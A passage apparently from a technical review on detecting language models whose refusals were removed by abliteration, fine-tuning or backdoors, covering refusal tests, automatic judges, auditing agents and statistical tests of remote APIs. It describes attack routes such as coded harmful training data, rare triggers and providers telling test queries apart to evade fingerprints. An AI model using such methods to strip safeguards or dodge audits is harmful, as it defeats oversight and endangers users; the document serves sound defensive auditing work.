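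A low gap ratio and a high energy fraction are typical of plain abliteration. If the ratio is near 1 and the energy fraction is high, the cause could be removal along several directions, but also a merge, an ordinary adapter or stronger refusals. For a merge, Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate each model's share if the reviewer supplies a list of candidates. For a merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An uncensored model in the merge would probably explain the flag.

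The reviewer then has to test whether the model still refuses. Messenger's test with 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes per model on a data-center graphics card. At that speed, testing the 150 flagged models in the example would take 5 to 7.5 hours, and testing all 1,000 uploads would take 33 to 50 hours. A large hub could test them all and use the audit as separate evidence. It should then look more closely at any model that refuses the test requests even though its weights and activations resemble those of an abliterated model.

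## Testing refusals and other behaviour

The most direct way to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests is to send it some. Anyone who can send the model prompts and read its answers can do this, including a customer of a remote service. The checker draws harmful questions at random from a large pool and flags the model if it answers too many of them.

Even a very short test can work. Suppose the checker asks 10 questions and flags any model that answers at least 4. If the model would answer a share $p$ of the whole pool, the chance of a flag is

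$$P(\text{flag})=\sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

If an intact model answers 5% of the pool, the test wrongly flags it in about one in 1,000 runs, and if a tampered model answers 87%, the test misses it in about one in 19,000. The threshold shouldn't be much lower, because flagging every model that answers even one question would flag the intact model in 40% of runs.

The calculation assumes that the checker draws the questions independently. Ten questions about the same subject provide less information, because a model that answers one will probably answer the others.

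### Comparing a model with its own baseline

Few intact models are as strict as the one in the example. In Messenger's tests, standard chat models complied with between 5% and 95% of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57%, so the ten-question test would flag the intact model 92% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, asked ten intact models the same 972 harmful questions. Young then abliterated each model with four or five methods, which gave 42 edited versions, and asked these the same questions. Young used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to identify refusals. The table shows the share of questions that the eight larger models refused.

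| Model | Intact | Edited, four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2409 | 56% | 4–33% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 4–29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77% | 4–47% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83% | 4–34% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84% | 11–68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 27–74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% | 0.6–90% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90% | 14–74% |

No single refusal-rate threshold would separate all the edited models from the intact ones. The least affected edited version of Qwen3.8 refused 74% of the questions, as many as the intact Mistral Small 3.2 and far more than the intact Mistral Small 2409. But every edited model refused less than its own original, except for a version of Gemma 4 on which the edit had failed.

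The checker therefore needs a record of how the intact model answers. The number of questions needed depends on how much the edit changed the model's refusal rate. The weakest successful edit in Young's experiment lowered Gemma 2's refusal rate from 88% to 74%. The checker would need about 100 questions for a 95% chance of noticing that drop with a 1% false-positive rate. Published edits are often much stronger. One public version of Qwen3.8 refused only 1.4% of the questions, so ten questions would be enough to detect it.

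Asking both models the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because the checker can look only at the questions on which they differ. If the models are equally strict, each is equally likely to be the one that refuses such a question. If they differ on eight questions, the chance that the original model refuses all eight and the other answers them is then only 1 in 256.

Both models must also get the same system prompt and the same number of attempts. Many services add some randomness to a model's choice of words, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it later. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

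$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, it has about a 60% chance of giving at least one in 90 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked an intact Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful questions 100 times, without any jailbreak. For half of the questions, one automatic judge classified at least one answer as harmful. In the researchers' main test, with one attempt per question, the same judge classified no answers as harmful. A checker who asks a suspect model repeatedly and compares the result with a single-attempt baseline could easily mistake an intact model for a tampered one.

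### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The judge that needs the least computation is a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot". It can overcount refusals, because some models give a warning and then answer anyway. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) applied such a search to 900 answers from abliterated models and counted 72.2% as compliance. A classifier trained to recognize refusals and disclaimers counted 95.7% of the same answers as compliance.

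A keyword search can also count answers as compliant when they are not. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The measured success of this jailbreak was 96.0% by keyword search, but 2.7% when a language model scored the content of the answers. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

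Comparing a model with its baseline doesn't reliably cancel these errors, because editing a model can change how often the keyword search is wrong. In Young's 2026 experiment, the keyword search and WildGuard gave similar refusal rates for the intact models (83% and 80%), but different rates for eight abliterated models published by other people (23% and 6%). Much of the disagreement came from long answers with a disclaimer somewhere in the text. Searching only the first 100 tokens brought the two averages together for Young's own 42 edited models, but the rates for individual models still differed by 7 percentage points on average. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so WildGuard may have made some of the mistakes.

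Better judges also consider whether an answer is useful. StrongREJECT, which Hossain and colleagues used for the harmfulness scores in TamperBench, asks a language model whether an answer is a refusal and has it rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness. An answer with $s = 4$ and $c = 5$ scores 7/8, and a refusal scores 0.

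*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 730 answers in two collections. The best judge, JADES, divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one collection and 95% of the other, compared with 90% and 93% for StrongREJECT. Five of the six judges need a general language model, and Mu used an uncensored version of Qwen3.8 for all five because an ordinary model may refuse to judge harmful answers.

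Even a good judge's mistakes can noticeably change the error rates of a short test. On the first collection, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. Suppose a judge with that error rate also misses a tenth of the real successes. An intact model that answers 5% of harmful questions will then appear to answer about 10%, and the ten-question test will flag it once in 80 runs instead of once in 1,000. The real effect may be smaller, because plain refusals are easier to classify than the answers in Mu's collections.

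Harmless control prompts can reveal a bad judge. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes one judge that reported successful jailbreaks on 61–70% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On harmful prompts, the jailbreak success rate it reported was almost exactly the share of prompts that the model didn't refuse. The judge was therefore counting any answer as a jailbreak, whether or not the answer was harmful.

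Questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, can also help detect tampering, because intact models sometimes refuse them. Young included 350 harmless prompts in the 2026 experiment, and refusals on them fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was again the failed edit of Gemma 4. A checker who isn't allowed to send harmful requests to a service could compare the service's answers to these questions with the original model's.

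### Well-known questions and rare triggers

Many testers use the same few public collections of harmful questions. Messenger points out that an attacker can train a model to refuse those questions and still answer other harmful ones. Testers can guard against this by writing new questions and keeping them private. If the original model refuses public and private questions about equally often, but the suspect model refuses 48 of 50 public questions and only 5 of 50 private ones, someone has probably prepared it for the test.

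The subjects of the test questions matter even if nobody is trying to cheat. Young's 972 questions included 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled, and the rest came from public collections. After the same kinds of abliteration, Gemma 4 refused 49 percentage points more of the code requests than Gemma 2 did, but 7 points fewer of the public questions. A tester who used only the code requests would have concluded that Gemma 4 was harder to abliterate, while one who used only the public questions would have concluded that Gemma 2 was.

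A backdoor is much harder to find by asking questions. If a share $p$ of the checker's prompts contains the trigger, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the number of prompts needed to meet it at least once with 95% probability:

$$K=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Prompts for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
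| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Testing 3 million prompts at one per second takes 35 days. A large hub could run them in parallel, but an attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. If the trigger is five words in sequence from a list of 10,000, there are $10^{20}$ possibilities. The prompt must also contain a harmful request, since a backdoor that only removes refusals may have no visible effect on harmless requests. Running ordinary user traffic through the model would therefore reveal very little, even if the traffic included the trigger.

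### Whether ordinary benchmarks reveal tampering

Most of the evidence suggests that tampering does little measurable damage to a model's other abilities, such as its knowledge or mathematics. A checker who can't guess the trigger is therefore unlikely to detect tampering by testing those abilities.

The TamperBench attacks worked on all 21 models even when they could lower a model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance with the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used from the knowledge test. For a model that scores 45%, a tenth is 4.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points.

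Without the limit, some attacks did much more damage to the model's other abilities. When the researchers chose the most harmful result regardless of those abilities, a full fine-tune of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. It would be easy to detect this model with a benchmark, but an attacker who wanted useful harmful answers would have no reason to keep it.

A low score can also have an innocent cause. A version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained to resist tampering scored about 18% on the same test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Anyone who treated low scores as evidence of an attack would have wrongly flagged this model.

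Abliteration may affect a model's mathematical ability more than its knowledge, but not consistently. In the 2025 comparison, Young applied three abliteration tools to three models and tested the models on grade-school word problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Intact | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
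| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Each mathematics score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Only two of the nine edits, both made with Heretic, lowered the score by clearly more than that. One of them lowered Yi-1.5's score by almost 19 points, while an edit made with another tool slightly raised the same model's score. No edit lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by more than 1.6 points.

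The newer edits in Young's 2026 experiment also did little damage. Across the 42 edited models, the average score on five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Removing refusals more thoroughly didn't necessarily reduce ability more. Four public abliterated models refused less than Young's best edit of the same original, and their average scores stayed within one point of the original's. However, one experimental method lowered Gemma 4's average score by 21 points and its score on a coding test by 53.

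Bit flips are no easier to notice from benchmark scores, since PrisonBreak typically lowered them by only two or three points. An unexpected drop is a good reason to examine a model, but a normal score is almost no evidence that its weights haven't been tampered with.

### Auditing agents for fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers has an advantage over other checkers because it can read the training data, but searching that data for harmful examples isn't enough. An attacker can choose examples that each look harmless but together teach the model to misbehave, or can hide harmful content in a code that the model learns during training. The fine-tuned model may then refuse every plainly worded test question.

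Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave the task to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, which can use several tools in any order. It can read individual training examples or get a summary of the whole set from a cheaper model, which reads the examples 100 at a time. It can send the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. It can also run Python code and ask either version of the model a standard set of 330 harmful questions.

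The most useful tool lets the agent adapt the 330 questions to what it has found in the training data. For example, if an unusual phrase appears many times in the data, the agent can add it to every question and see whether the fine-tuned model stops refusing. The agent can use the data to choose which triggers to try, so it doesn't have to search through millions of them. In one audit, the agent learned a code from three training examples and used it to send both models a harmful question. The original model didn't understand the question, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer, which the agent decoded.

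At the end of an audit, the agent gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. The service can decide the score at which it blocks the model's release.

The researchers tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Eight were the results of attacks from earlier research:

- Two attacks taught the model to obey a certain system prompt even when the request was harmful.
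- Two hid harmful training content in a code.
- One mixed 1% harmful examples into an ordinary dataset.
- Two trained the model to write insecure code, which can make it behave badly in other ways too. In one of them, the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger.
- One used number sequences written by a misaligned model, which can pass on some of that model's behaviour even though the numbers look meaningless.

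The other five models had ordinary purposes, such as following instructions or writing in Kashmiri. OpenAI's content filter found nothing harmful in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset with 1% harmful examples, it flagged some ordinary examples but none of the harmful ones.

The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. For attacked models, the table shows the share of audits in which the agent raised an alarm, at two false-positive rates.

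| What the agent could use | Detection at 0% false positives | Detection at 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| The 330 standard questions | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and its own questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus adapted standard questions | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

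When the agent could only question the models, it did little better than guessing. The training data alone was more informative than either kind of questioning, and most of the improvement came from combining the two. With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. The number sequences were the hardest to detect, because nothing in them suggests what to ask.

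The headline detection rate of 56.2% is less certain than it looks. There were only 100 audits of ordinary models for each set of tools, so a false-positive rate of 1% means one false alarm. Avoiding that alarm would have cut detection to 6.2%. Even if the audits had been independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of more than 5%. They were not independent, because they covered only five models. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they used to measure the result.

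Some false alarms were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very helpfully or coherently, and training on ordinary instruction data can also weaken refusals. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it classified the data as false medical information. A more capable agent won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms because, as Egler and colleagues note, a strong auditor can jailbreak a harmless model with clever prompts and then wrongly attribute the result to the fine-tuning.

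Audits of the same model varied, so the researchers had another agent read ten audit reports, investigate further and give a final score. Using only the training data and its own questions, this method caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Ten audits and a final review would cost at least $10, which a service could probably afford. Having people review every flagged job may cost more. If 10 of every 1,000 fine-tuning jobs were attacks, the best single-agent setup would catch about 6 of them and also flag about 10 ordinary jobs.

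Attackers could also adapt by using a code that the agent can't learn, or by including training examples that tell it to ignore anything suspicious. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed. Newer language models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, though attackers can use them too.

A more recent method adds a specially trained adapter to a fine-tuned model to get it to describe what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that this method identified hidden behaviours better than any other method tested on 56 models that their developers had trained not to admit those behaviours when asked. These were behaviours such as flattery and secret political loyalties, so it isn't clear how well the method would find a hidden loss of refusals.

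### When the answers are enough

If a model openly answers harmful requests that the original model refuses, the checker can tell that its safeguards have weakened without inspecting its weights. This works for most models that people publish as uncensored, including some that other checks miss, such as DarkIdol. The answers don't show who weakened the model or whether they meant to, so a platform needs other evidence to accuse an uploader.

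Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If a model refuses all 50 randomly chosen questions, the checker can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 6% of the questions in the same pool. This estimate doesn't cover prompts with a trigger, coded requests or subjects that the pool leaves out. For those, the checker needs the training data or the weights, or a trusted way to confirm that nobody has changed the model.

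## Testing whether a remote service runs the original model

A customer of a remote service cannot hash the model's file or measure its activations, and few services offer attestation or proofs of inference. But if the model is open-weight, the customer can download the published version, verify it and run it on a trusted computer. The customer can then send the same prompts to this copy and to the service, and compare the answers.

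Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two identical models can answer the same prompt differently, and a single mismatch doesn't show that the models differ. The customer has to test whether the service's answers and the original model's answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely from one as from the other. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

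### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for language model services. To measure how similar two answers $y$ and $z$ are, they line them up and count the positions where both have the same token:

$$k(y,z)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i=z_i\}$$

The test then compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

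$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the local copy, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, all to the same prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. Suppose the local copy answers "the red fox" and "the red hen", and the service answers "a red fox" and "a red hen". The two local answers match in two positions, and so do the two from the service. A local answer and a service answer match in 1.5 positions on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If both sources had the same distribution, the estimates would average zero over many repetitions.

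With only four answers, a value of 1 could easily arise by chance. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the customer mixes the answers from both sources, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the value. The customer repeats this several hundred times and flags the service if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This keeps the false-positive rate at about 5%.

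Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, collecting an average of ten continuations per extract from each source, up to 50 tokens long. With these 250 continuations per source, the test had a median detection rate (power) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It had more trouble telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights, a difference most customers wouldn't mind. Counting only identical continuations worked much worse, because two continuations of that length are rarely the same.

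The test can detect fine-tuning even from answers on subjects unrelated to the training data. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B on computer code at a low learning rate and tested it on the Wikipedia extracts. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half of the time. A customer worried about a fine-tuned jailbreak may therefore be able to detect one with ordinary prompts.

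In summer 2024, the researchers also tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. They flagged eleven, including all four from Perplexity. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. They also varied less than the original's, so different sampling settings could partly explain the result.

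### One answer per prompt

Users rarely ask a service the same question ten times, so a dishonest provider might treat such requests differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The test uses 100 prompts from real conversations, and the local copy answers each one 100 times.

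The local copy also scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks, so less likely tokens raise it. For example, an answer whose four tokens ranked 1, 1, 3 and 10 would score (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 2.30) / 4 = 0.85.

The customer then calculates where the service's answer falls among the $m=100$ local ones:

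$$r=\frac{\#\{\text{local answers with a lower score}\}+U\cdot\#\{\text{local answers with the same score}\}}{m}$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 36 local answers score lower, two score the same and $U$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 0.37. When the service runs the same model, $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 values should fall in each tenth of the range. To measure how far the values depart from an even spread, the researchers sort them from smallest to largest, as $u_1$ to $u_n$ for $n$ prompts, and calculate the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

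$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With only two prompts, evenly spread values of 0.25 and 0.75 would give 0.04, while 0.8 and 0.9 would give 0.37.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sent a share of requests to an altered model, and they averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0% to 100%. For a change that the test can't detect, this average is about 0.05, the false-positive rate.

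| Change | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreaking instruction (six cases) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 4-bit quantization (three models) | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit quantization (three models) | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

Both tests used 100 requests to the service. The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test, again using ordinary conversations as prompts, detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data.

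The MMD test can react to trivial differences in formatting. It flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same service 19% of the time. Even an unmodified copy on a different graphics card set off the rank test in 6–9% of trials and the MMD test in 8–14%, somewhat more than the intended 5%.

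### Comparing a service with its own past

Nobody outside the company can run a local copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. A customer can still compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, or a reseller's answers with those of the official service.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, use simple statistics of a service's text to test whether it runs the original model. They had five OpenAI models each write 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets, and measured features such as word variety, emotional tone and pronoun use. For each feature, they compared two collections of text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions and is also used in the drift measurements on weights.

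Testing many features creates a problem of its own. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, an unchanged model would fail at least one test 64% of the time. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall rate below 5%. Another option, Fisher's method, combines the p-values $p_i$ of $k$ tests into one number:

$$\Psi=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

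If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, $\Psi$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 0.08, neither significant alone, combine to about 0.04. But features of the same text are rarely independent, so this method can exaggerate the evidence.

Dima and colleagues found that these features can distinguish one model from another. They studied swaps between models, mixtures of two models' text and hidden instructions, so their results provide little evidence about detecting small changes to one model's weights. The method also needs thousands of texts, compared with 100 to 250 answers for the other tests. Its main advantages are that it works on closed models and needs no graphics card. Like any comparison with past outputs, it can't detect tampering that happened before the first texts were collected.

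### Differences between honest services

All these tests check for any difference, and even honest services differ in many ways. Providers choose their own sampling temperature (how random the choice of words is), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts, usually without telling anyone.

For each experiment in *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) listed 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including several levels of quantization, and raised each test's threshold until no configuration would cause many false alarms. With these thresholds and 200 requests, their versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with a different model. This result shows that much of the older tests' sensitivity came from assuming that an honest service uses exactly the customer's settings. The tests could still be useful against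 a provider that ran a tampered model for every request, which would be easier to catch.

Their own method, API-TAIL, tries to separate differences in settings from differences in the model. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the local copy, compared with what that copy would expect of its own answers:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the expected value and variance of that surprise. Suppose that under the local copy, the total surprise has an expected value of 25 and a standard deviation of 6, and the service's answer has a total surprise of 46. Then $z$ is 21/6 = 3.5. API-TAIL first picks the temperature at which the $z$ values add up to nearly zero, which corrects for shifts that affect all the answers. It then counts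 the answers with $z$ above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit, which was between five and eight out of 200.

API-TAIL's false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. Its detection rate for 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was Qwen3.6-27B, an older release of the same model. API-TAIL detected nothing in one of these three, which used long answers and the developer's own service as the source. Mei and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned or abliterated copy, but such a copy is usually even closer to the original than the previous release is, so it may be at least as hard to detect.

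One honest provider openly adds its own system prompt, and its endpoint failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A customer whose endpoint fails an audit should therefore first ask the provider about system prompts, quantization and sampling settings, and repeat the test with the local copy set up the same way.

### Audits of resellers in 2026

Recent audits have focused on companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers that don't disclose where their answers come from. Eleven failed a check meant to identify a model from its answers. For example, two of the resellers responded to requests for GPT-5 with answers that looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

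The researchers also ran the MMD test, using the official services as the reference. On endpoints they had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged 4.67% of those running the claimed model and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. On the resellers' endpoints, the result depended heavily on the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers when the prompts were competition mathematics problems, and failed at all three when they were harmful requests.

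The test found a real difference between the resellers' version and the official one, but this did not show that the resold version had lost its refusals. When Zhang and colleagues measured harmfulness directly with several kinds of jailbreak prompts, the resold version gave less harmful answers than the official one. With one jailbreak, its harmfulness score was about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for the official service.

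In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. The test flagged seven of the ten low-priced resellers and two of the other ten. One reseller's version of Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right, while the official service got them all right.

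When the researchers repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model. Some resellers may have switched models, but the researchers never retested the official services against themselves, so they can't say how many verdicts would have changed by chance. They also note that extra instructions, different settings or stored answers can lower a score without any change of model.

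*KBF* (2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge in a similar way. It detected all 155 substitutions tested on 16 commercial endpoints and produced no false positives in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%.

Such questions work well for detecting when a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but they are unsuitable for detecting a parameter-level jailbreak. Abliteration barely changes a model's knowledge, so an abliterated copy of the advertised model would probably answer correctly and pass.

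### Choosing prompts that can reveal lost refusals

Neutral prompts can reveal tampering only if the tampering changes the model's answers to them. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to do this, based on experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, but a narrower change may not. Neither group tested abliteration or backdoors.

Suppose a tampered model differs from the original only on harmful requests, and a customer runs the rank test with 100 everyday prompts, two of which are harmful. Tampering can then affect at most two of the 100 ranks. If the other 98 are evenly spread, two extreme ranks raise the Cramér–von Mises statistic by no more than about 0.04, but the test flags a difference only when the statistic exceeds roughly 0.46.

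The customer can avoid this by running one test on neutral prompts and another on requests that the original model refuses or answers only sometimes. Pooling the two sets would dilute the evidence. A two-sample test on the second set doesn't need a judge to decide which answers are harmful, as a refusal-rate test does. It can detect, for example, that the local copy tends to begin with an apology and the service doesn't. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a model that has lost its refusals from one that words them differently, so somebody still has to read the answers when the test finds a difference.

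Comparing the two results also helps narrow down why a service differs from the original model. If it differs on every kind of prompt, the cause could be quantization, a system prompt or a different model. A difference only on sensitive requests suggests a change in refusals, though an added safety instruction or a separate content filter could also cause it.

### Fragile fingerprints

Instead of sending more prompts, a checker can look for prompts whose answers change when the weights change even slightly. These prompts are called fragile or sensitive fingerprints.

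Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the first token's raw score is higher by $d$, and the model chooses only between these two, the probability of the first token at temperature $T$ is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

With an exact tie, $d$ is 0 and the model picks each token half of the time. If a small change to the weights raises $d$ to 0.01, one token's probability at the usual temperature of 1 rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and a checker would need many thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of answers is enough. If one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature hides the change, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

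Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties fairly common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues found them by sending very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping the prompts that produced different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Their test records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later sends each prompt three more times to see whether the mixture of answers has changed.

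In tests on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method had an AUROC of 0.90 across fine-tuning, deleted weights and added noise. The AUROC was still 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At a similar cost, an MMD test had an AUROC of only 0.61.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer, larger model. None of the changes suggests an attack. A method this sensitive can also react to a new graphics card or a software update, so an alarm justifies little more than running a refusal test.

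The method is also mainly useful for comparing a service with its own past behavior. Prompts that produce a tie at one provider are more likely than others to produce one at another provider of the same model, but the correlation is weak. A customer therefore can't expect ties found on a trusted local copy to appear at an honest service.

Ownership fingerprints have the opposite purpose. They let a developer prove that a service runs a stolen copy of its model, so they must survive whatever the thief does to the weights. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the developer adjusts a model so that its answers to 192 natural questions, each with two acceptable answers, secretly encode the owner's name. The 192 bits form 24 groups, and an error-correcting code can recover the name even if up to eight groups contain mistakes. On three models, recovery succeeded every time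 after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging.

A jailbroken copy would probably still carry such a mark. Finding it shows that the service's model descends from the developer's, which helps rule out a cheap substitute from another family, but it does not show whether somebody has since removed the refusals.

### Sensitivity makes test queries distinguishable

A dishonest provider can defeat fragile fingerprints if it can tell test queries from ordinary ones, because it can then answer the tests with the original model and other queries with the tampered one. No design can remove this weakness entirely. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that test queries must become easier to distinguish from ordinary ones as they become more sensitive.

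For a given collection of possible modifications, let $s(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen modification changes the model's answer to query $x$. Let $\Delta$ be the average of $s$ over test queries minus its average over ordinary queries. The balanced accuracy of a rule for telling the two apart is the average of the share of test queries it labels correctly and the share of ordinary queries it labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The theorem says that the best possible rule satisfies

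$$\text{balanced accuracy}\ \ge\ \frac{1+|\Delta|}{2}$$

In the proof, a rule can be any function $h$ that gives each query a probability of being labelled "test". If $h$ averages $a$ on test queries and $b$ on ordinary ones, it correctly labels a share $a$ of the test queries and $1-b$ of the ordinary ones, so its balanced accuracy is $(1+a-b)/2$. Since $s$ takes values between 0 and 1, it is one such rule, with $a-b=\Delta$. The best rule therefore has a balanced accuracy of at least $(1+\Delta)/2$. If $\Delta$ is negative, swapping the labels gives the same bound with $|\Delta|$.

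For one fingerprinting method, modifications changed the answers to 45.8% of test queries and 7.1% of ordinary ones. Because the gap is 0.387, some rule for telling the two kinds of query apart must reach a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + 0.387)/2, or 69.3%. Another method had a gap of only 0.059, which guarantees 52.9%. These are lower limits, and in the experiments a provider that knew which method the checker used could tell the queries apart far more accurately. Once the provider filtered out the queries it recognized, each of the five methods needed at least 2,589 queries for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, compared with 221 for ordinary inputs.

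All of these experiments used image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. The proof doesn't depend on what the queries are, so the theorem also covers language models, as long as the checker can tell whether an answer has changed. The percentages may be quite different for language models.

### How many ordinary prompts are enough

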